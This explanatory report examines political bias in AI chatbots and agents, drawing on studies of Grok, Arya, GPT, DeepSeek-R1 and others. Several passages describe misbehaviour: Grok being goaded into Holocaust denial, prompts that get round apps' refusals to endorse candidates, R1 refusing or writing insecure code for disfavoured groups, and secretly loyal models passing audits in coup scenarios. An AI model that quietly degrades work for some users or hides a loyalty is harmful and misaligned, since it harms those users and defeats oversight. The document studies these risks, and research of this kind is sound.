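Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. Musk has promoted it as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke", according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. He has also vowed to make it "politically neutral", as Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes. These aims conflict whenever Musk dislikes an answer the model gives without prompting from him.

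In July 2025, a user of Musk's social network X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates" (too few births to keep a population from shrinking). The fix replaced one judgement with another, since evidence can't settle which of these is the biggest threat.

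Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes this exchange and a broader comparison by the New York Times. The newspaper put the same political questions to the May and July 2025 versions of Grok, and more than half the answers moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. The Brookings researchers think fine-tuning is the most likely cause, but a rewritten system prompt would explain a one-day turnaround at least as well.

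Some of Grok's answers in this period went far beyond ordinary conservatism. It promoted Holocaust denial and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and once called itself "MechaHitler", according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot pushes Trump's 2020 election conspiracy theories*. Free Systems blames hasty changes that Musk pushed through. The Decoder blames xAI for neglecting safety guidelines while users of X goaded the model. Musk called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", according to Branch (2025). Branch's opinion piece, *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI Undermines Its Own Rules*, argues that federal agencies broke the government's own order against "woke AI" by adopting Grok.

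These explanations are compatible, because loosening a chatbot's restraint so that it will voice unpopular opinions also makes it easier for users to lead it into worse ones. The copy of GPT-4.1 trained on right-leaning economics also became more extreme in both directions. Presumably nobody at xAI intended "MechaHitler", so the episode is better evidence of lost control than of successful indoctrination.

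Screenshots of single answers are hard to interpret. TAG24 reports that users later posted screenshots in which Grok claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Guardian reporters could not reproduce the replies by that evening. xAI may have changed something during the day, or the answers may have been rare. Conservatives have examples too. In *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* (2025), a writer at the conservative site PJ Media showed Grok a California ballot measure and complained about its advice.

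Brookings researchers tested Grok and six other chatbots more systematically in late 2025. They used the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, whose 16 questions place people between "progressive left" and "faith and flag conservative". For each question, they generated three answers and entered the most frequent. If a chatbot declined to choose, they repeated the demand up to five times.

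Grok scored noticeably further right on the compass than it had in David Rozado's earlier results, while the other mainstream chatbots did not. But Pew's quiz placed the same Grok on the left, as an "establishment liberal", so whatever xAI had changed had not made it consistently conservative.

### Arya and Truth Search

Gab, a right-wing social network, describes its model Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". In the Brookings tests, Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the compass and scored at the far right on Pew's quiz. When asked in that quiz to rate each party from 0 to 100, Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer.

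Arya was also erratic. Its three answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the options into strings such as "agreeStrongly". The researchers regard Arya as a successful case of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning did produce the conservative answers, it may also have damaged the model's ability to follow simple instructions.

Neither quiz does much to test the Christian half of Gab's claim. The compass has some propositions on religion and sex, but a Catholic and a Baptist could answer them alike and still disagree about baptism. A church could test its chatbot more precisely than a party can, because a catechism already lists questions with approved answers.

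Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, runs on Perplexity, a commercial engine that answers questions using web sources. The Brookings researchers found little sign that Truth Social had changed anything except the list of sources. Every answer cited the same handful of conservative outlets, often for articles that had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for broadcasters, only one of the cited articles dealt with public broadcasting, and another was about Trump at the United Nations.

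Yet Truth Search scored left of centre on both axes of the compass and landed in the "outsider left" group on Pew's quiz. A user who judged its politics by its citations would have wrongly concluded that it leaned right. The conservative sources probably had little effect because the model could answer a general question about public broadcasting without them.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots by asking for short written answers instead of giving them a quiz. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) used questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed to resemble what people ask chatbots. The questions cover topics such as the electoral college, single-payer health care and the death penalty.

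The Post queried six models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a developer's software use a model without the consumer app. It used a system prompt to instruct each model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level and not in the first person. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The shares in the table come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder.

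| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Both products with a conservative reputation gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones, though the evidence is much stronger for Arya than for Grok. The table lists the OpenAI model's single purely right-leaning answer as 3%, which implies about 30 questions. On that count, Arya gave 15 purely left-leaning answers and 1 purely right-leaning one, while Grok gave 12 and 10. If Grok were equally likely to take either side in its 22 one-sided answers, a gap of two or more would still occur about 83% of the time. Grok argued only for the right far more often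 than the others did, and its gap is too small to show that it leans left overall.

The Post also asked every model each question five times. An open OpenAI model, which had matched the reporter's categories in 98% of cases, sorted the answers. The shares stayed fairly stable, so chance variation in the answers cannot be the main cause of the results. A different set of 30 questions could still give different shares.

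OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more space to add context. The word limit probably raised the number of one-sided answers, though what a model leaves out when space is short is also a form of bias. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words in about 28 of 30 cases, so the limit doesn't explain why the models differed so much.

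The scoring is also flawed. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model would have to treat that consensus or those rights as debatable to count as balanced. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which counts as balance under the scoring.

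Other tests rank the same companies' models differently. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Vetto, which sells none of the chatbots it compared, had a simulated user talk to each model for 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged whether the model stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini came last in this test but was the most balanced model in the Post's. The two tests may be measuring different things, since a model can present both sides in its first answer and still give way to a user who keeps pushing.

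Arya's results are the hardest to reconcile. It was the most conservative chatbot in late 2025, but half a year later it gave a purely right-leaning answer to only about one in 30 questions. Gab may have changed the model in between. The quizzes also required Arya to state a preference, while the Post let it describe a debate. Arya's conservatism may also have come mostly from its system prompt. Brookings' researchers used Gab's paid product, with Gab's instructions, whereas the Post sent its own system prompt through the API. If the Post's prompt replaced Gab's, the newspaper tested the underlying model without the instructions that may have made it conservative. Asking the same questions with and without Gab's instructions would settle this, but nobody has published that comparison.

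Grok may have been deliberately adjusted on individual topics. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, and The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's own view and suspects an intervention. That is plausible, but Grok gave about ten purely right-leaning answers, and some of them would match Musk's opinions even without an intervention.

A company's ownership also doesn't reliably predict its models' scores. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a forum post critical of the Post's method, reports that every model except one release of Grok scores on the left in political quizzes. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is currently the furthest left on both axes, while the older GPT-4o is among the most moderate. OpenAI's politics presumably did not change that much between the two releases.

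### What China's rules produce

China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The ruling party can therefore impose its positions on every domestic developer at once, which no party in a competitive system can do.

One reported effect is that models refuse to answer political questions. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* cites research in which models from China did so more often than models from other countries. The refusal rate doesn't show why, because training, a system prompt or a separate program that blocks certain words could all cause refusals. A test that sorts answers into left and right also misses them. Refusals can serve a government well, since a user who gets no answer about a banned subject doesn't hear the opposition's case either.

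When Chinese models do answer, they can favour the state, as they did in the descriptions of leaders that Buyl and colleagues collected. The primer also mentions unpublished work that found models showed a stronger pro-government bias when prompted in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Some of what looks like obedience to the rules may therefore come from censorship's earlier effect on the text available for training.

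China's rules give the state control over the subjects it cares about, but they seem to have little influence on American questions. DeepSeek's model gave purely left-leaning answers in 70% of cases in the Post's test, second only to OpenAI's. It argued against the death penalty, which China itself carries out, so that opinion can't come from state doctrine and more likely comes from English-language text or the outputs of other companies' models. "Left" in the Post's test means the American left, and a model's agreement with American progressives about the electoral college doesn't show whether it is loyal to the Chinese Communist Party.

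### Nearly 500 races

In October 2026, Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who leads the research and design studio Convovo, published a test in which his team used the API to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races. The prompt demanded one name and added "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT chose Democrats in 97%. They picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

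The low agreement follows almost entirely from the other two figures. Suppose the models had chosen independently, with Grok picking Republicans 92% of the time and GPT picking Democrats 97% of the time. They would have agreed in about 10.5% of races, which is the sum of 0.92 × 0.03 for Republicans and 0.08 × 0.97 for Democrats.

The percentages also exaggerate the strength of the lean. A forced choice has no option for "slightly better", so a model with a mild but steady preference for one party could choose that party's candidate almost every time. The study does establish that each model leaned consistently across hundreds of candidates, and that the two leaned in opposite directions. But Parikh said Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment.

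Both models could search the web. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok more often looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT more often searched for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican, while Grok was more likely to look up both. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

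Parikh tested the models without these sources by switching off web search for a sample of 30 races and supplying the candidates' names.

| Without web search, 30 races | Democrat | Republican | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Without search, GPT still chose Democrats in 24 of the 25 races where it made a choice (96%), almost the same share as with search. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights and mostly settled before it searches. For Grok, he said, the search terms and sources determine the result.

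His conclusion about GPT is convincing, at least for this prompt. Removing the sources hardly changed the outcome, so they can't be the main cause. OpenAI probably didn't need to intend this outcome, since reward models trained on ordinary human ratings tend to score left-leaning statements higher.

The conclusion about Grok needs more support. Without search, it declined to choose in 27 races and picked three Democrats, too few to count as a lean, so the test provides very little evidence about which party its weights favour. Grok also writes its own search queries, and either its weights or a hidden instruction could make it look up immigration and crime before health care. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every API request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, roughly 900 words of ordinary English, which the researchers could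 neither read nor remove. Those tokens might describe Grok's search tools or contain political guidance.

The question may also have affected which sources Grok looked for. Voter guides recommend candidates and news agencies generally don't, so a model told to name a candidate may be more likely to search for a guide. Its answer would then depend on whose guides are easy to find. If so, Grok would lean less to the right when a user asks a more open question. That would fit its nearly even split in the Post's test, though the Post used an older version.

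A better experiment would give both models the same documents on each candidate, then give each model the pages the other had found. If Grok chose Democrats after reading the pages GPT had found, the earlier difference would have come from the sources. If it still chose Republicans, the cause would have to be the weights or the hidden text, and only SpaceXAI could tell which, by removing the text.

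Truth Search had conservative sources too, but its answers stayed left of centre. The questions may explain the difference. A model's training data includes many arguments about public broadcasting, but it may include almost nothing about a first-time candidate for Congress. Sources should affect answers most on topics that the training data barely covers, so a party with little money might achieve more by publishing voter guides than by training a model.

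### What the consumer apps do

OpenAI objected that the study used a developer API with a prompt that required a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. In the researchers' first test, the consumer versions of both chatbots had also declined. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get round the apps' safeguards and that the resulting choices largely matched his earlier results. He also argued that the same preferences would appear in general conversations about which issues matter most.

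Anthropic made a similar complaint about another study that autumn. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested chatbots' election information, partly through an API. An Anthropic spokesman said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the API. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. But the study mainly tested factual accuracy, such as registration deadlines, so a safeguard against endorsing candidates could still work in the app and be missing from the API.

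Princeton researchers tested the ChatGPT app just before the November 2026 midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

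These results mostly support OpenAI. When users named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party, but only by 0.10 standard deviations, which is far too little to make a chatbot that favours one party favour the other.

ChatGPT was less restrained after the vote. The team repeated the experiment with 167 users between 11 and 14 November, putting the questions about voting in the past tense, and published the results in *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), and most of these favoured Democrats. In Texas, for example, in an answer about corporate corruption, it called the Democrat James Talarico the closest match and then gave a table of his positions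 alone. It made 17 of the recommendations with memory on and 17 with memory off.

Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. After the election, none did. The researchers can't say whether ChatGPT's answers changed because it lost this source, because the election was over, or because the questions were in the past tense. Any of these explanations would mean that part of ChatGPT's neutrality before the election depended on a rule or a source for upcoming votes. The preference that Parikh found in the API may already have been present then but hidden, although 34 answers are weak evidence for that.

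ChatGPT's answers to a set of news questions that the team asked in both rounds scored −0.93 and −0.92, nearly a full point towards the Democrats. This is the closest measurement of the lean in the product that people use, but with a Republican in the White House, some of the lean may reflect unfavourable news about the government. OpenAI, by contrast, estimates in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That estimate covers every kind of conversation, including requests for recipes and code, so it can be correct even if a noticeable share of the political answers are slanted.

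The chatbots were less restrained in longer conversations. In October 2026, Yale researchers had about 2,500 regular chatbot users in 35 states ask about the elections in their own way, according to *دراسة أميركية* ("American study"), an Arabic article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. When users asked for a recommendation without revealing their opinions, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of these conversations. After users explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

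The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations favoured a party, and matching a voter to the candidate who shares her views need not be partisan. But they point out that the questions a chatbot asks affect what users tell it, and therefore what it recommends. If each chatbot asks voters about the same subjects it searches for, voters will tell GPT more about health care and abortion, and Grok more about immigration and crime. The two could then recommend different candidates to the same undecided voter, even if each recommendation fit the views she gave.

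## What does a political bias do once the system acts for people?

Suppose a city uses an agent to screen applications for small community grants. A tenants' union that campaigns for higher property taxes and a taxpayers' association that campaigns for lower ones both apply for money to run free evening classes on filling in tax forms. The agent looks up each group, decides which sources to trust, ranks the applications and may refuse to handle some. It also does work for the winners, such as building a sign-up page. The two projects are identical, so a fair agent would treat the groups alike at every step.

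### Do answers predict decisions?

An agent's score on a political questionnaire may be a poor guide to what it will do. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with their votes on real referendums. On the questionnaire, all 66 models fell in a narrow band to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time. The other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but in the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

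A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict the direction of its votes. But with only eight models, a correlation had to be about 0.7 or higher to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed.

The models may also have memorized some of the results. The prompts included the title and date of each referendum, and GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 97.9% of cases. Centrist parties are often on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that reproduced memorized outcomes would look centrist. Repeating the test with referendums held after the models' training would rule out memorization.

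Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral Large on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so Barmettler calls this an aversion to change rather than a political lean. A grant agent with the same tendency would reject both the union and the association, but it would still favour groups that already have funding over groups asking for the first time.

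### What the agent looks up and whom it trusts

An agent can favour one side before it judges anything, by choosing what to search for. GPT and Grok did this in Convovo's election study, where they looked up different policy topics. If a grant agent looked up the union's work with poor families but the association's donors, it would collect very different information about two identical projects.

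A system that acts for people has to decide which sources to believe. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models do this. The researchers showed each model pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would show no preference between outlets. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones.

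Some preferences for sources are sensible. In a similar test with research papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% for computer vision papers. Other preferences make less sense. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the outlet's name, but in only 53% when it saw its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted name.

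The researchers also had models choose among real articles on AllSides, a site that shows left, centre and right coverage of the same news. The choices depended more on the outlet than on the content. This may explain part of the left-leaning skew that earlier studies found in models' news recommendations, since a model may pick an article because it treats the outlet as reliable, regardless of the article's content. The taxpayers' association's application would still suffer if the only newspaper that covered its classes were one the model treats as unreliable.

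Telling the models to ignore the source had little effect. The outlets they said they preferred often differed from the ones they chose, so the city couldn't reliably learn its agent's preferences by asking it.

### Ranking the applications

The clearest way to test a ranking for bias is to change one detail and keep everything else the same. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a test for racial bias that uses pairs of résumés differing only in the candidate's name. The direction of the bias reversed between generations of models, so a city that had tested last year's model would know little about this year's. The city could test for political bias in the same way, by submitting one application twice, once in the union's name and once in the association's.

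A small bias in scores can matter a lot when few applicants succeed. Suppose both sides' applications are equally good on average and their scores follow the same bell curve, but the agent marks one side down by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the cut-off lets half of the favoured side's applications succeed, 42% of the other side's do. If only 10% of the favoured side's succeed, the other side's rate is 6.9%, almost a third lower.

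Much of the evidence on partisan bias in decisions comes from content moderation, where researchers have large sets of posts with known labels. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment. The researchers continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on news or Reddit posts from the left or the right, which produced four versions. They then trained every version on the same examples to detect hate speech and false political claims. On one of the two hate speech datasets, the four versions had almost the same overall accuracy, between 88.3% and 88.8%, but their accuracy differed depending on which group the posts attacked.

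| Extra pretraining | Hate speech against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against men | Against white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 85.63 | 86.22 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 86.20 | 85.13 |
| Right-wing news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.93 | 86.35 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 83.69 | 86.86 |

The left versions scored one to two points higher on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also say that the right versions tended to do better on hate speech against men and white people. The figures support this only narrowly for white people and are mixed for men, where the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts had the lowest score of all.

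The double standard was larger for false claims. The version trained on left-wing news scored about 91 on average for claims from five right-leaning outlets and about 87 for claims from five left-leaning outlets. The researchers report the opposite pattern for the right versions. For example, both right versions accepted a false claim about record crime that quoted Donald Trump, while both left versions accepted a false claim about water prices that quoted Bernie Sanders. The original RoBERTa rejected both claims.

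A prompt can have a similar effect. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six open models judge posts or memes while playing characters from the four corners of the Political Compass. Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, but the characters differed in how readily they flagged content. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 31.5% of posts as hate speech when it played right-wing authoritarians and 36.7% when it played left-wing libertarians. The left-wing characters caught more of the real hate speech (83.5%, against 73.8%). In both cases, about half of the posts the model flagged were not hate speech.

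Civelli and colleagues also used posts that attacked political groups such as communists or Republicans. They report that the characters tended to defend their own side and play down harm to the other. The researchers had picked the most extreme characters from a collection of 200,000, so an ordinary party prompt would probably have a smaller effect.

In both moderation experiments, a check of overall accuracy would have missed most of the bias. Similarly, a city that measured only how often its agent agreed with human reviewers could find high agreement even if most of the agent's mistakes went against one side.

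### Refusals and poor work

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, found that political topics can affect the quality of the code a model writes. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 120 descriptions of the customer, plus a version that mentioned no customer, and ran each combination five times. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. On 85 answers that a human also graded, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

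When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code, although none of these details were relevant to the programming tasks.

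The Tibet figure proves little by itself. It rests on 250 answers, and if the baseline does too, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons. We would therefore expect three or four such gaps among the 120 descriptions compared with the baseline, even if the customer made no difference. The effect was most pronounced for topics sensitive to Beijing, which is stronger evidence.

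R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then answered only that it couldn't help. The researchers ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow China's rules on "core socialist values" gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected its programming, as happens in emergent misalignment. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have trained R1 to refuse requests containing such words but only partly succeeded, so that R1 sometimes wrote a poor program instead.

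The cause might also be less specific to China. The customers named in CrowdStrike's test included the Islamic State. If Western models also write worse code for the Islamic State, then R1 may have the same general tendency to do worse work for groups it has learned to treat as bad, and only its choice of groups would be specifically Chinese.

A smaller model built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. A developer outside China could therefore pass R1's bias to its own model by training on R1's output.

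Poor work is harder to detect than a refusal. In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group but left the administrator's page and the users' data open to anyone. A site for a football fan club had milder flaws. The tenants' union can complain if the city's agent refuses to build it a sign-up page, but if the agent builds one that exposes the name of everyone who signs up, the union may not find out until someone misuses the list.

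Models can also refuse users on one side of American politics more often than the other. In *Framing the Narrative*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts that described the user, and failures to answer were more common when the description suggested a conservative.

A model may also serve some people worse because it predicts their wishes less accurately. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, six models predicted liberals' policy preferences more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists, even after the researchers balanced the training data. If such a model voted or negotiated for its users, it would represent liberals better. The liberals in the sample may have had more uniform opinions, which could explain the gap without any fault in the models.

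### The official who approves the recommendation

A city would probably have an official approve the agent's recommendations, but the agent may influence that official. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to a biased model. About half of the 299 American participants were Democrats and half were Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told the participants beforehand that the model might be biased.

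In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end). They then asked the model about the topics and gave their opinions again. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who talked to the conservative model as for those who talked to the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model raised these odds about fourfold for members of both parties.

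Some combinations had no clear effect. The conservative model didn't reliably increase Republicans' support for conservative topics, perhaps because that support was already high. The liberal model didn't increase support for liberal topics compared with the neutral model, which had moved people toward supporting them.

In the other task, participants played a mayor who divides money among four services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people who talked to a model whose political bias opposed their own.

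| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Compared with the neutral model, the conservative model had a clear effect on Democrats in education and veterans' services but not in the other two areas. The liberal model had a clear effect on Republicans in education and public safety.

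Conversations averaged only five exchanges. The three models used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different considerations. The conservative model's messages focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's focused on equity and vulnerable residents. An official who checked such a recommendation for false statements or manipulative language might find none.

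Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect participants from its influence. About 54% of those who had a biased model recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their shifts and those of the participants who didn't recognise it, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

The researchers think knowledge of AI reduces the effect slightly, but their evidence is weak. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the result was clear in only one comparison. The researchers also included knowledge as a control variable, which can show whether knowledgeable people changed their views differently overall, but not whether the biased models influenced them less. They measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so the changes may not last.

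### Models that adopt the user's politics

An agent's political bias may vary from case to case. In *Framing the Narrative*, researchers asked ten models about ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia while varying the political signals in the prompt. They found that models tend to shift towards the politics that the user's words or background imply, a tendency they call "ideological mimicry".

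In one test, researchers changed only a loaded term, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". The new wording shifted answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of cases for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of cases on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

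The effect was larger (1.14 points) when the question contained a political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Some of this effect may be a reasonable response to a different argument.

The researchers also gave the models short biographies of the user. Answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

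One number is therefore not enough to describe a model's politics. A rough formula with two is

$$\text{stance}=b+s\,u$$

where $b$ is the model's position when it knows nothing about the user, $u$ is the user's politics from −1 (conservative) to 1 (liberal), and $s$ is how far the model follows the user. The gap between a liberal and a conservative user is $2s$, so the biographies give values of $s$ between about 0.3 and 0.7. A party that trains a model on its manifesto changes $b$, but if $s$ is large, the model may still give way to users from the other side. The formula treats both directions alike, which the models did not. Loaded wording and premises moved them about three times as far towards one side of an issue as towards the other.

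Open argument may affect a model's position less than wording does. Barmettler cites a study in which models kept their original position on up to 95% of topics when pressed with arguments.

Grant applications are full of political signals. The union might write about "working families" and the association about "hard-earned money". If the agent reads each application separately, it might be sympathetic to both, and the effects could cancel out. But if an official writes the agent's instructions in one side's vocabulary, every decision could tilt the same way. The researchers measured only stated positions in single exchanges, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger in practice.

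Mimicry could also change the direction of the influence that Fisher and colleagues found. A model with a fixed political lean would pull users from both parties in the same direction, but one that mimics its users might move them further apart.

### One model in many offices

Human officials are biased too, and in some ways an agent is easier to check. A city can send an agent the same application a thousand times, changing only the group's name, which it can't do with an official. If the city finds a bias, it can correct every copy of the agent at once.

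But when many offices use copies of one model, they also share its errors. Suppose that individual decision-makers' biases have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the average bias of $n$ decision-makers is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

For 100 officials with a correlation of 0.2, this is about $0.46\sigma$, so more than half of the typical bias cancels. For 100 copies of one model, the correlation is close to 1 and almost nothing cancels. A taxpayers' association that loses in one city because of the agent's bias would probably lose in every other city that uses the same agent.

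Using models from several companies may do less to offset political bias than one would expect. Barmettler found that leading models from 19 families agreed with each other on the Swiss questionnaire more (92.3%) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%). In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), all 41 models leaned Democratic when researchers told them to answer as an American voter. *IssueBench* (2025), which tests models as writing assistants, found them closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues.

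These studies measured whether models share opinions, but not whether they make the same mistakes in decisions. Some models also differ sharply, as Grok and GPT did when they recommended candidates from opposite parties, so combining models with different politics may still be useful. When Feng and colleagues combined their partisan versions of RoBERTa, accuracy at detecting false claims was 90.9%, against 88.6% for the best single version. But combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so a fair test would compare this mixture with a combination of versions from one side.

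An agent's political bias is also harder to detect than a human official's. Colleagues and journalists can find evidence of an official's party membership and past decisions, but an agent's bias may be in its weights or in a system prompt that applicants never see.

Someone could also hide a loyalty on purpose. Forethought, a research organisation, discussed this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. The worry is that a small group could secretly train AI systems to serve it, and that governments and armed forces would rely on them because they behaved normally in tests. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to take part in a coup or warn others, but the copies of a secretly loyal model might all comply. CrowdStrike's results illustrate how a hidden loyalty could pass a test, though they aren't evidence of such a plan. R1 wrote less secure code when certain names appeared in the prompt,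 and an auditor who didn't try those names would have missed the flaw.

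## What happens when AI systems serve rival causes?

If one group can train an agent to act for it, its opponents can too. This could lead to conflict if groups race to build a system that prevails over all others, in which case they may neglect safety to get there first. It could also lead to conflict if existing agents work against each other on behalf of opposed groups. Grok and GPT recommended candidates from opposite parties, but this was disagreement rather than conflict, because neither tried to obstruct the other.

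### Racing to build the system that prevails

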